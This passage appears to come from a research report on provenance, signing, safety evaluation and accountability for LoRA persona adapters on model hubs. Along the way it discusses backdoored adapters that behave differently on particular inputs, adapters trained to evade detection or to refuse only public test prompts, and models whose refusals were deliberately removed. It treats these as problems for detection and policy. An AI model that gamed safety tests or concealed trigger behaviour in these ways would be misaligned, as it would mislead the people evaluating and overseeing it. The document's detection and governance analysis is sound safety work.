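A hash identifies a file by its contents. SHA-256, the method Civitai uses, always produces a 256-bit code, whether the file is a 35 MB adapter or a 3.4 GB model. No one can feasibly construct another file with the same code, so if the hash in a record matches the hash of a download, the record describes exactly that file. But anyone can calculate a hash, so a match doesn't show who wrote the record.

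A digital signature adds the signer's identity. The signer has two mathematically linked keys, a private key that creates signatures and a public key that lets anyone check them. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry coalition on AI security, describes the procedure for a model with several files:

1. The signer's software calculates a hash of each file and lists the hashes in a manifest.
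2. The software signs the manifest with the private key and saves the signature.
3. The recipient's software checks the signature with the public key.
4. It then recalculates the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest. A single mismatch makes the check fail.

For a LoRA adapter, the manifest needs to include the configuration file. If the signature covered only the weights, it would still be valid after somebody changed α.

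A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed these files and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't prove that the signer trained the adapter, because anyone can download someone else's adapter and sign it as their own. It also doesn't show how the adapter behaves, since a maker can sign a dangerous adapter as easily as a safe one.

A signature also can't show whether the maker's statements are true. Suppose a maker signs a record stating that an adapter was trained only on public-domain plays. The signature proves that the maker made this claim, but the training data might have included private chat logs. CoSAI's remedy for a false claim is for people to stop trusting whoever signed it. That could harm a company with a reputation to protect, but a pseudonymous hobbyist can open a new account.

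A signature can help a producer show that someone else altered a file after its release, but it does not excuse the producer for problems that were already there. CoSAI therefore goes too far in claiming that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability" when a model fails.

### Current standards and their adoption

The main standard for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing, from the Open Source Security Foundation. It works with any model format and several kinds of key (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). The kind of key affects how much a signature reveals. Anyone can generate a key at home, and nothing links such a key to a person until its owner publishes it somewhere recognisable.

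Sigstore, a signing service that works with the standard, makes this link through the signer's existing online account. The signer logs in, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that connects the account to the signature. A public log records the signature. If two people claim the same adapter, the log can show who signed it first, but the person who trained it may have signed later or not at all.

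Large companies have been the first to adopt model signing. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM's *Signature verification* explains how to check the company's Granite models against a named IBM address. These signatures help users avoid altered copies of official models, but they don't identify who made an adapter for those models.

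A trial on Kaggle, Google's site for sharing datasets and models, is more relevant to hobbyists. According to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), the site automatically signed models during upload using the uploader's Kaggle account, so uploaders did not have to learn anything about keys. The same approach on Hugging Face would show which account uploaded each adapter, even after somebody copied the files and their signature to another site.

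If signing were voluntary, many adapters would probably go unsigned, judging by ordinary software. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion code changes, and the developers who signed were disproportionately security-conscious. Makers who expect trouble over an adapter would have even less reason to sign it.

A signature can also protect a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what went into a product. SPDX and CycloneDX, two formats for software bills of materials, have begun to add fields for AI models. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) describes a tool called AIBoMGen that creates and signs such a list during training, including the datasets and software environment. Other systems use hardware security features to support the record. These tools make it harder to invent a training history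 afterwards, but the maker has to choose to train with them.

### Following one adapter downstream

Suppose the maker of a persona adapter signs a complete provenance record. Somebody then merges the adapter into its base model, a redistributor quantises the merged model, and a registry offers the quantised copy. The original signature is still valid for the adapter, but it doesn't cover the merged model or the quantised copy.

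| File | Does an earlier hash match? | What the person responsible would have to sign |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | There is no earlier file | Hashes of the adapter and base model, with the training data and settings |
| Merged model | No, because the file contains new weight matrices | Hashes of the base model, adapter and merged model, with the strength and software used |
| Quantised copy | No, because the conversion changes the stored numbers | Hashes of the merged and quantised models, with the conversion settings |
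| Registry entry | Yes, if the registry stores the same file; no, if it changes the format | The hash of the file it received and of anything it added, such as a system prompt |

CoSAI calls for a new signature whenever somebody fine-tunes, quantises or otherwise alters a model. Each new record can include the hash of the previous one, so that a user can follow the signatures back to the adapter's maker. A redistributor only has to attest to which file they started with, what they did to it and which file resulted, and doesn't have to vouch for the persona's behaviour.

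Other people can check some of these statements. Merging and quantisation are calculations, so someone with the original files can repeat them with the same software and settings and compare the hashes. Small differences in software or hardware can change the result, and then they have to compare the weights directly. Checking a claim about training is much harder because it requires the training data and enough computing time to repeat the run.

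If the person who merged the adapter kept no record, signing the file later cannot supply the missing information. A redistributor can truthfully attest only to the file's hash and the page it came from. Still, redistribution is so concentrated that a few accounts could make a large difference by having their conversion software write and sign the record at the same time.

### How complete are the records?

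Estimates conflict on how many models have a model card. Laufer and colleagues put the share without one at a third, while *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* gives more than 50% in one passage and more than 60% in another. The first figure is more reliable because Laufer and colleagues requested every model's card themselves. The atlas paper also reports that fewer than 30% of models have a parent listed, but some of the others have no parent, so not all of them have incomplete records.

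Documentation also gets shorter as people modify models. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's model card was on average about twice as long as its child's. They could trace some families through nearly 40 generations, but only where makers had recorded the relationships. A blank base-model field can therefore separate a model and all its descendants from the rest of their family tree. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) reports 3.02 million recorded links among about 1.86 million models, but that total doesn't show how many models lack a recorded parent, because a merged model can have several.

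Erfan and colleagues measured what an automatic tool could extract from the pages of 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads. The tool found a licence for 73% of the models, a dataset for 39%, training settings for 25% and a safety-risk assessment for 10%. Almost every bill of materials had something in the description field, but only 211 descriptions (0.22%) contained more than placeholder text.

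Some of the gaps probably come from the tool. It found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, which is hard to believe when Hugging Face asks for one in its guidance. The parent model is the most important fact for tracing an adapter, but the study doesn't report how often the tool identified one.

In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) trained software to predict missing metadata from each model's configuration file and tags. In a snapshot from January 2025, more than half of the fields for licences and methods of modification were empty. The predictions increased the number of family lines with a known series of modifications from 31,795 to 131,788.

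The predictions are useful for studying the hub as a whole, but they are weak evidence about an individual file. A predicted licence doesn't show that anybody granted it. The study also covered only models with a file called "config.json". PEFT adapters store their settings in a file with a different name, so the study probably left out many of them.

The most detailed figures for adapters come from image generation. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 63,288 image LoRAs from a large hosting platform. Only 21% had a detailed training header, a block inside the weights file that included the learning rate and information about the training images. Another 45% had a much shorter record, with the base model, the length of training and one trigger word.

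The difference depended largely on which training program the maker used. If the same is true of persona adapters, changing what popular programs save by default could improve records more than asking thousands of hobbyists to write better cards. The base model's family was identifiable for 98% of the image adapters, but the family alone doesn't identify the exact version. Uploaders could also change the information, so even a detailed header might be false.

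### Tracing a model without records

When records are missing or false, researchers can compare a model with its possible parents. Fine-tuning usually makes fairly small changes to the weights, so related models are more alike than models trained separately.

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, distinguished descendants from unrelated models by removing a pattern common to networks of this type and comparing what was left. In tests on small networks and GPT-2 models, every related pair scored higher than every unrelated pair (AUROC 1.0). The descendants included quantised models and models with merged LoRA adapters. The method also correctly classified ten public Llama 2 models, three related and seven unrelated.

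Searching an entire hub would be harder. If a test wrongly matched one unrelated model in every 1,000, a search of 3 million models would produce about 3,000 false matches. An evaluation on ten Llama 2 models is far too small to rule out that error rate.

A similarity score also doesn't show which model came first. *Witness Overlap* (2026) addresses this by adding a third model from the same family to the comparison. It relies on the observation that models fine-tuned from the same parent tend to move away from it in different directions. The changes from a parent to two of its children should therefore have little in common. The changes from one child to its parent and to its sibling overlap, because both begin by undoing that child's own training.

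These methods compare complete models, not unmerged adapters. If a persona has been merged into a model, an investigator can subtract the exact base model's weights and check whether the difference matches BA, the weight change from a suspected adapter, although quantisation would make the match less exact. The investigator needs a copy of the adapter to do this, so the check is harder if a hub deletes a banned adapter without keeping a copy.

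If a persona is available only through a chat service, investigators have to rely on its answers. *Stemma* (2026) describes a test that uses the source model's internal probabilities to choose revealing prompts but needs only text from the suspected copy. Similar answers are more ambiguous evidence than similar weights. *TokenPrint* (2026) notes that two models may behave alike because they share training data or are good at the same tasks. A persona adapter could make the origin harder to trace, since it is meant to change how the model writes.

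*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests whether one model descends from another by using the order in which the original model saw its training examples. Later examples partly overwrite the effects of earlier ones, so a descendant's text can retain traces of that order. The test needs a record of the order, which the developer may not have published.

Many tests choose the most similar candidate as the parent, even if the true parent is missing from the list. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) instead proposes returning a set of possible parents with a statistical guarantee. A set would be less convenient for an investigator, but safer than blaming the developer of the closest match.

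Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat many of these tests. They can reorder a network's units without affecting its answers, which makes simple comparisons of weights unreliable. Extensive retraining and merging can also obscure a model's relationship to its source. *Stemma* assumes that nobody has altered the suspected service to recognise or filter the test prompts. Comparing weights also misses a model that learned only from another model's answers, because it inherited no weights. Some licences may still treat such a model as a derivative.

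Correctly matching an adapter to its base model may still do little to identify its maker. Liu and colleagues found just over 1,000 adapters for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct alone, so tracing an anonymous file to that model would leave many possible makers. The actual maker might also never have published under a traceable name.

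## Can anyone establish how an adapter will behave before it is used?

Even a truthful provenance record doesn't show what an adapter will do. To find out in advance, a hub or user can load the adapter and give it test prompts, or analyse its weights without running it. Testing gives direct evidence, but only about one set-up and a limited range of requests. Weight analysis is much faster and has produced some impressive results, mostly on small collections of adapters that researchers made themselves.

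### What does a test result apply to?

A test result depends on the base model and several settings as well as the adapter. If an evaluation record leaves out any of these, users can't tell whether the result applies to their own set-up.

| Part of the configuration | How it can change the result |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the base model | The same adapter modifies different weights, which made Chen and colleagues' film-tagging adapters less accurate |
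| Adapter | A maker can replace the file without changing its name |
| Scale | Doubling α doubles the change to the weights, but need not double the change in behaviour |
| Prompt | A persona prompt alone can make a model give more unsafe answers |
| Quantisation | Rounding can erase a small change to a weight or enlarge it |
| Other adapters loaded | They may modify the same weights |

With two base versions, three scales, four prompts and three levels of quantisation, a single adapter can run in 72 configurations. A maker could reasonably test the recommended configuration and describe it exactly, and a redistributor who quantises the model could repeat the test on the new copy. Conversation length also matters, since prompted personas can become safer as a conversation goes on.

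The record also needs to name the person or model that scored the answers. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) tested some adapters that had stopped producing coherent text. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, rated 99.4% of their answers unsafe, while GPT-4o rated none of 300 harmful. The answers were repetitive nonsense, so a record that gave only Llama Guard's score would make a broken adapter look dangerous.

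Llama Guard also missed harmful help in two answers from an adapter built to be harmful. In both, the model declined the request and then offered related help towards the same goal. A search for typical refusal phrases could miss this too.

### How much can 330 prompts show?

Paul used HEx-PHI, a public set of 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. If an adapter's true harmful-compliance rate is p, the chance that it refuses all 330 is (1 − p)³³⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.009, so an adapter that refuses every request could still have a true rate as high as 0.9%, at 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of prompts gives approximately the same upper limit.

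| Prompts, all refused | Highest true rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 330 | 0.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

At a rate of 0.9%, a user who made 100 such requests would have about a 60% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. HEx-PHI has an average of 30 requests per category, so even a perfect overall score leaves a good deal of doubt about any one category, such as violence.

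This calculation assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of the requests the adapter will receive, which they aren't. Real users phrase things differently, build up a scene over many messages and try again after a refusal. A maker can also train an adapter to refuse the exact questions in a public test.

Small changes are hard to detect for the same reason. If an adapter complies with 11.2% of 330 requests, the margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points. The five harmlessly fine-tuned Llama models in Han and Takahashi's study lost 1.1 points of safety on average. On a 330-prompt test, that loss would be about four extra failures, which could easily be chance.

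Adding more prompts to a test doesn't help if the test measures the wrong behavior. HEx-PHI checks whether a model carries out harmful requests, but a persona that encourages eating disorders can urge a user to starve in reply to an ordinary message about lunch. A maker of companion personas would need separate tests for how the character responds to distress, to signs that the user is a child, and to attempts to end the conversation.

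### Combined and hidden behaviour

People can load several adapters at once, for instance one for a character and another for a style of prose. The most popular base model in Liu and colleagues' count has about 1,000 adapters, and 1,000 adapters can form 499,500 different pairs.

Running 330 prompts on each of those adapters separately would produce 330,000 answers to mark. Testing every pair would produce about 165 million, even with one scale and one system prompt. There are also more than 166 million groups of three. A hub could limit testing to popular combinations, but it usually can't see which adapters people load together on their own computers.

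An adapter can also behave differently on particular inputs that an ordinary test may not include. Researchers reported in March 2026 that adapters that pass safety tests when tested individually can be unsafe when combined.

### How often do makers publish test results?

Most makers publish no test results. In *Responsible AI in the OSS*, Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues scanned the model cards of 456,545 usable models on Hugging Face in June 2024. Excluding placeholder text, 15.9% of the models had some form of evaluation on their cards, and only 2.2% had information about risks, biases or limitations.

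They then looked more closely at 7,092 models whose size and training data were public (the paper's abstract gives the number as 7,902). Of these, 23.2% had an evaluation and 7.9% described risks. These rates are higher probably because makers who publish their training data are more careful about documentation in general. Both samples include models of every kind, so the rates for persona adapters could be quite different.

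Makers who publish an evaluation of their model are more likely to describe its risks. After allowing for factors such as team size and popularity, the odds of a risk description were about 2.5 times as high for models with an evaluation. The researchers call these models "149.2% more likely" to have risk information, but that figure refers to odds. The probability was roughly 14% with an evaluation and 6% without one, so most makers who published an evaluation still said nothing about risks.

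Competition seems to make developers less likely to document risks. Among 789 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the odds that a model came with risk information fell by 53% for each standard deviation increase in accuracy. The leaderboard ranked models by their scores on subjects such as school science and mathematics, so a developer could do well on it without testing for harm.

Lack of time is another likely reason for the gaps. Individuals had contributed almost 88% of the usable models, and larger teams were more likely to describe risks. Chakraborti and colleagues also cite an internal Hugging Face study in which people found that the risk section of a model card took the longest and was the hardest to complete. Shorter forms and ready-made tests might therefore help hobbyists more than further appeals to responsibility. Chakraborti and colleagues recorded only whether makers had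 filled in these sections, not whether the contents were accurate or adequate.

A published safety score can also be an advertisement. The maker of the modified GLM-5.3 model, for example, publicised the model's low refusal rate. Makers of uncensored models have a reason to publish such tests and to make refusals look as rare as possible. If a hub displayed harmful-compliance rates on every page, cautious users could avoid the worst models, but people looking for a model without safeguards could also find one more easily.

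### How to read an adapter's weights

Software can break the numbers in an adapter file into simpler parts. The usual method is singular value decomposition, which rewrites the change BA to one weight matrix as a sum:

BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

In each term, v is a pattern in the activations entering the matrix, u is the pattern the adapter adds to the output when v is present, and σ is the strength of the effect. A rank-8 adapter has at most eight terms per matrix. An ordinary computer can calculate these terms quickly, without the base model or any prompts.

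Anyone analysing an adapter should examine the product BA rather than B and A separately, because doubling every number in B and halving every number in A changes the file but not the adapter's behaviour. In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) found that this matters in practice. Three programs that read the raw numbers of language adapters did little or no better than chance at identifying which emotions were in the training text.

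Researchers then calculate a few summary statistics and train a classifier on adapters whose history they know. One statistic is the effective rank, which measures how evenly the strength is spread among the terms. To calculate it, they divide each σ by the total to get a share p, compute H = −Σ p ln p, and raise e to the power H. Eight equally strong terms give an effective rank of 8, while one dominant term gives a value close to 1.

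### A study of 38 language adapters

Paul used this approach to test whether an adapter's weights reveal harmful training. He made 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. He trained some of them on human preference ratings that he had reversed, so the model learned to favour answers people had rejected. He measured the size, spread and direction of each adapter's changes in two kinds of matrix, and separately tested the adapters' behaviour with the HEx-PHI benchmark.

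| How Paul made the adapters | Number | Average harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on good answers | 10 | 11.2% |
| Preference training with harmlessness ratings reversed | 8 | 26.6% |
| Preference training with helpfulness ratings reversed | 6 | 15.3% |
| Conversion of steering vectors into adapters | 10 | No valid figure, because the text was incoherent |
| Left over from an earlier experiment | 4 | No separate figure |

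The classifier separated ordinary adapters from altered ones without error. It also perfectly distinguished the two kinds of reversed preference training, which differed only in the ratings. The direction of the changes was the most informative feature. Their size mostly reflected how long the training lasted.

But the test set contained only 11 adapters, two to five of each kind. Eleven correct answers out of 11 are compatible with a true error rate of up to 24%. The test of distinguishing the two kinds of reversed training used five adapters. When Paul repeated that comparison using only one of the two kinds of matrix, the 95% confidence interval for the score ran from 0 to 1, the whole possible range.

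The test was also fairly easy. Within each reversed-rating group, the adapters had the same settings and random seed and differed mainly in how long Paul had trained them, so the test adapters closely resembled those the classifier was trained on. The ordinary adapters also came from a different training method, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise the method rather than the harm.

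The results for adapters made from steering vectors support this concern. Researchers often score a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen target above a randomly chosen non-target. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A classifier trained on the preference-trained adapters scored 0.00 on the steering-derived ones, because it rated every one of them as healthier than every preference-trained adapter.

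A hub that relied on this classifier could therefore pass a harmful adapter made in an unfamiliar way. It is less clear how common this problem would be, because the steering-derived adapters produced nonsense. Paul acknowledges that a faulty conversion might have caused the complete failure, and that it might not occur with other working methods.

The classifier's score tracked harmful behaviour, but only coarsely. Across 24 adapters that still wrote coherent text, the score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with harmful compliance, and most of that correlation came from the difference between the ordinary and altered groups. Adapters trained on reversed helpfulness ratings also scored near the maximum, although they complied with only about four percentage points more harmful requests than ordinary ones. The classifier had detected unusual training, which does not necessarily make an adapter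 dangerous.

### False alarms on a large hub

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) used a larger test set in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*. They looked for adapters that somebody had altered to behave differently on particular inputs. For each of three small language models, they trained a detector on 400 ordinary adapters and 100 altered ones, using 20 statistics per adapter. None of the three detectors made an error when tested on 50 new adapters of each type.

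The ordinary test adapters came from datasets that the researchers had also used to train the detector. They covered tasks such as mathematics and question answering, and none was a persona adapter. Training a model to talk like a pirate could change its weights in an unusual but harmless way, and the study doesn't show whether the detector would raise a false alarm. The researchers also assumed that adapter makers were not trying to evade detection.

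Even a low rate of false alarms could overwhelm moderators. The table applies the calculation used for the 330 prompts to three weight-based detectors, including one by Africa and colleagues for image adapters.

| Detector | Harmless adapters tested | False alarms | Highest false-alarm rate still plausible | False alarms among 100,000 harmless adapters at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul | Five at most | 0 | At least 45% | At least 45,000 |
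| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | 50 per base model | 0 | 5.8% | 5,800 |
| Africa and colleagues | 627 | 0 | 0.5% | 480 |

The true rates may be much lower. But Hugging Face appears to host hundreds of thousands of adapters, and a test on 50 is too small to establish that a detector is accurate enough to remove files automatically. The detector could still help moderators decide which adapters to run first.

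### Screening image adapters for abuse material

Weight analysis is especially useful for image adapters that may produce child sexual abuse material, because generating test images could itself be a crime. Africa and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute avoided both illegal images and harmful adapters by training harmless adapters on synthetic faces of adults, youths and children. They then tested whether a classifier could tell the age group from the weights. For each modified matrix, they used only u₁, the main pattern that the adapter adds to the output.

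The classifier distinguished the three groups with an AUROC of 0.993. It did not confidently assign any of 627 adapters for unrelated subjects, such as birds and textures, to an age group. Changing the adapter's strength made no difference, and 4-bit quantisation lowered the AUROC only to 0.990. This is useful because people often rescale or compress adapters before sharing them.

However, the researchers never tested the detector on an adapter that produces abuse images. The detector recognises the age of the people in the training pictures, so it might not distinguish such an adapter from one for illustrating children's books. A practical screen would need to detect the combination of children and sexual content, and moderators or the police would need a lawful way to confirm its results.

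Accuracy may also fall when adapters come from unfamiliar sources. The researchers trained a detector to recognise bird adapters from one photo collection and tested it on bird adapters from another. The AUROC was 0.77 in one direction and 0.85 in the other, compared with 0.957 when the training set included both collections. The detector still worked, but much less well than the headline figures suggest. Adapters from thousands of strangers are likely to vary more than adapters trained on two photo collections.

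### Finding subjects that a maker did not disclose

A detector for one known type of content won't find everything an uploader might leave out of a description. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that tries to discover an image adapter's subject without hints. The software uses the adapter's weights to find prompts to which it should respond strongly. It generates images from a short list of these prompts, with and without the adapter, and looks for a consistent subject that appears only when the adapter is loaded.

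The full collection contained 164 adapters for real people, invented people, anime characters and artistic styles. In a test on some of them, the software had to accept each adapter's true subject and reject one wrong subject. Of the subjects it accepted, 98% were correct (precision), and it accepted 98% of the true subjects (recall). One wrong subject per adapter is a fairly easy test, and the tested adapters all used a readable name to call up their subject.

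When the name was meaningless, the average discrepancy between the generated images and the subject rose from 0.129 to 0.252 (0 is a perfect match), still within the researchers' limit of 0.3 for a match. They also trained some adapters to defeat the search. It missed the subject in only 4% of those that could still produce it, though the researchers tried just one such strategy.

A moderator could use the resulting images as evidence, a clear advantage over an unexplained risk score. But the software looks for one main subject, so it could miss a second. Qiu and colleagues did not test merged or quantised adapters, and they caution that finding nothing does not show that an adapter is harmless.

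### What carries over to language models?

Image and language adapters use the same mathematics, since both store a change as BA, but a persona is harder to define than a face. "Cruel to people who are upset" describes a pattern of behaviour across many conversations, so a moderator cannot check for it by looking at a single picture. Anyone running a search like Qiu and colleagues' would have to compare long conversations with and without the adapter and decide which differences matter.

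Han and colleagues tried one method on image and language adapters to identify features of their training data, such as hair colour in photographs or emotions in text. The AUROC was 0.90 for face-image adapters, 0.74 for bird-image adapters, and only 0.61 for language adapters. The tasks differ, so the gap may exist partly because emotions are harder to classify. Still, 0.61 is not far above guessing, and a hub could not rely on the method to identify a persona's character.

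The method was much better at predicting a language adapter's test score. For adapters trained on school science questions, it predicted accuracy from the weights with an average error of about 0.3 percentage points. The adapters had all learned the same task with different training settings, which probably made prediction easier. A similar program might estimate how often a persona adapter would comply with harmful requests, but somebody would first have to test a large and varied collection of persona adapters to provide the training data.

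That work might not need repeating for every release of a base model. A version of the method trained on face adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.4 worked almost as well on adapters for version 1.5 (AUROC 0.892) as one trained on version 1.5 adapters (0.893). Those two models are closely related and share an architecture. For less closely related models, Africa et al. and Puertolas Merenciano et al. trained a separate detector for each model, and the latter needed 500 adapters per detector.

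## Could provenance and evaluation records make anyone accountable?

Records can help hold the maker of a harmful adapter accountable, but only if someone also finds the maker, applies a rule and imposes a consequence. For most persona adapters, at least one of these steps is missing.

### What accountability requires

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is a person or body entitled to judge the actor. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about EU institutions, but *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) notes that the definition has influenced recent work on algorithms. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, adds the standards by which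 the forum judges. Under LAAF, accountability exists only when every element is present.

| Part | For a persona adapter | What a record contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable actor | A maker, redistributor or operator whom somebody can reach | An account name, which may be a pseudonym |
| Standard | A hub's rule, a licence term or a law | Nothing |
| Evidence | How the actor made or changed the adapter, and how it behaves | Most of what is needed, if the record is true |
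| Someone entitled to judge | A hub, court, regulator or community | Nothing |
| Consequence | Removal, a lost account, damages or a damaged reputation | Nothing |

Bovens distinguishes accountability from transparency because publishing information doesn't mean that anyone will scrutinise it. A popular anime image model on Hugging Face illustrates the difference. *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025) quotes its model card, in which the maker admits that many of the merged components came from a leaked model whose training images might be illegal. The maker also says users are responsible for any explicit images. Despite these unusually frank disclosures, the model was still online and had one of the site's most persistent communities.

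The consequence can be bad publicity instead of a legal penalty, according to Bovens, who also notes that an ombudsman can expose a failure and leave others to act on it. Outside researchers who test adapters could do something similar. Their tests matter for companion personas, whose users may be too distressed or embarrassed to complain.

### A hobbyist weakens refusals by accident

Suppose a hobbyist trains a pirate persona on harmless dialogue and the adapter weakens the model's refusals. A truthful provenance record would show nothing wrong. An evaluation record could reveal the problem, but only if it included a test of the model's refusals before and after the adapter was applied.

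With that result, the maker could retrain the adapter, an application developer could choose another one, and the hub could add a warning. But the law rarely requires hobbyists to test anything, and nobody has settled how much an adapter may acceptably reduce refusals. Publishing results may also put honest makers at a disadvantage, because an adapter with a poor score looks worse than one that nobody has tested. A hub could reduce this problem by displaying "not tested" as prominently as a bad result.

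Punishing a hobbyist for the original mistake would make little sense. Punishment is easier to justify if the hobbyist sees the evaluation result and keeps promoting the adapter as safe, because the record then shows that they knew about the problem.

### A maker openly removes refusals

People who deliberately remove a model's refusals usually advertise it. Their records may be thorough, listing the base model, the method and how often the modified model complies with harmful requests. In these cases the evidence is complete, but people disagree about whether the maker did anything wrong.

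A hub can act if its policy covers the model, as Hugging Face did with one version of GLM-5.3. The base model's developer can object if its licence forbids removing safety measures, but several newer licences don't. More documentation would not settle whether legitimate uses, such as security testing and fiction, justify keeping the file online.

### An uploader lies

Suppose an uploader claims to have trained a companion persona on romance novels and tested it for self-harm, but trained it to encourage self-harm. A truthful record would expose this, but the hub has only the false one. Other people can check the test result by repeating the test on the same files, though they can rarely check the claim about training data.

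Once somebody discovers the lie, the false record becomes useful evidence. A signature can link the claim to an account, and an uploader who invented a test result can't easily plead ignorance. The hub could close the account, and a company that relied on the claim might be able to sue, but a pseudonymous uploader may still lose very little by lying.

### A redistributor drops the record

In the last case, a redistributor quantises a model that contains a merged persona and publishes it without the maker's record. A truthful record would let a user trace the copy back to the persona's maker. The redistributor knows which file they converted and how, and a hub could require them to disclose both before uploading.

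This is the easiest of the four cases to improve, but restoring the record wouldn't show that the copy behaves like the original. It also wouldn't settle who should be accountable for harm, since the redistributor may never have tried the persona and the maker didn't produce that copy. A hub's rule doesn't apply at other registries, where many people get their models.

### Are hobbyists willing to keep records?

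The most detailed evidence concerns image models. For *Policy or Community?*, Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026) interviewed 19 people in the United States who make and share these models, 17 of whom had other full-time jobs. Twelve wanted hubs to act decisively against models that could cause serious harm. But interviewees doubted that they could vouch for their own models, because they couldn't see inside the models they had built on or control what users did. One said that, without guidance, people dismiss safety work as time-consuming and optional.

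The interviewees liked the idea of a tool for recording a model's origins, mainly because it could protect them from blame and bring them attention. Kang and colleagues warn that creators may exaggerate or omit information about their sources to strengthen their claim to a model.

An honest record can also cause trouble for an adapter's maker. Many interviewees had scraped artwork without confirming its licence, and one worried that publishing on Civitai would lead people to question how he had built his dataset. If listing training data were mandatory, such makers would have to lie, admit possible infringement or not publish. A hub could let them file some details confidentially, but then other users couldn't check those details.

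Six interviewees shared models only in private channels with people they trusted. Some of these groups have most of what Bovens requires for accountability, since members know each other, agree on rules and can expel people. But the rules mostly protect members from having their work copied without credit. One interviewee's group did not strictly enforce rules against harmful models unless the harm affected members. Documentation tended to cover permitted uses and credit, and to include little about training. Strict requirements on public hubs could therefore push makers towards places with less detailed records.

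The communities on public hubs are usually too small and short-lived to take over this work. Choksi and colleagues examined 1.1 million models on Hugging Face and found that only 8.5% had any comments or proposed changes. Activity on a model lasted about six weeks on average and involved about two people. Role-play enthusiasts, like other groups, tended to move on to each new release. Contributors often improved documentation, but few were likely to be around months later to ask a maker about a harmful adapter. The study didn't cover Discord or Reddit, where more lasting communities may exist.

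Makers of language personas may differ from both groups. For example, they may have private chat logs to hide instead of scraped pictures, or no interest in building a public reputation.

### Partnership on AI's division of duties

Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* came out of a workshop that the non-profit held with GitHub in April 2024. It proposes 15 measures for open models and names the actors who should lead on each. Some measures have several lead actors, so the numbers below add up to more than 15.

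| Actor | Measures on which it leads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the original model | 12 | Testing for misuse before release |
| Application developer | 6 | Monitoring how people use the application |
| Hosting service | 5 | Moderating hosted models consistently |
| Person who adapts a model | 1 | Adding safety measures suited to the intended use |

People who adapt models have a supporting role in seven more measures, including testing and filtering training data. Redistributors have no separate role. The framework assigns model signing only to original developers, so everyone could follow it without producing a signed record for any persona adapter.

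The framework usefully separates misuse, such as deliberately removing safeguards, from reckless use by careless or uninformed people. Guidance and simple tests could help a hobbyist who weakens refusals by accident, but they won't deter someone who removes them on purpose.

Dividing the work this way means no single actor has to do everything, though Partnership on AI acknowledges that testing and tailored safeguards can be expensive for small developers. A more basic weakness is that the measures are voluntary, so an adapter maker who ignores them faces no consequence unless a hub or a law imposes the same duty. Even then, hubs enforce their rules through user accounts, which gives them more control over people who upload files than over people who download them.

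### Evidence that does not depend on the maker's word

Casper and colleagues set out 16 open technical problems for managing the risks of open-weight models. Their agenda includes proof of training, a cryptographic method for showing, without revealing the data, that a training run followed a stated process. A maker could use it to prove that a dataset excluded certain material. If hubs required such proofs, uploaders would find it much harder to lie about training data.

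Casper and colleagues think proof of training requires too much computation to be practical for models trained on trillions of pieces of data. It might be more practical for a persona adapter, which needs far less training, although each training step still runs through the whole base model. A more serious problem is that current methods can prove simple facts, such as whether a dataset contained a particular item, but not that a character treats distressed users kindly. Casper and colleagues expect proof of training to be useful for safety only in niche applications, even if it comes to require less computation.

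Watermarks are hidden signals that identify a model or its output. Quantisation, merging and further fine-tuning can make current watermarks undetectable, and shared personas commonly go through these steps. Software that infers a model's ancestry from its weights would need to make millions of comparisons to cover Hugging Face, and existing methods don't handle merges with several parents.

Developers of base models have shown little public interest in provenance techniques. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation for ten widely downloaded language-model families released in 2025 and found no mention of such techniques. Some developers may use them without reporting it.

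### Testing adapters at upload

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that several organisations share the work of testing community adapters before hubs list them. Hubs would then have evidence that didn't come from the adapters' makers, and could refuse to list adapters that failed.

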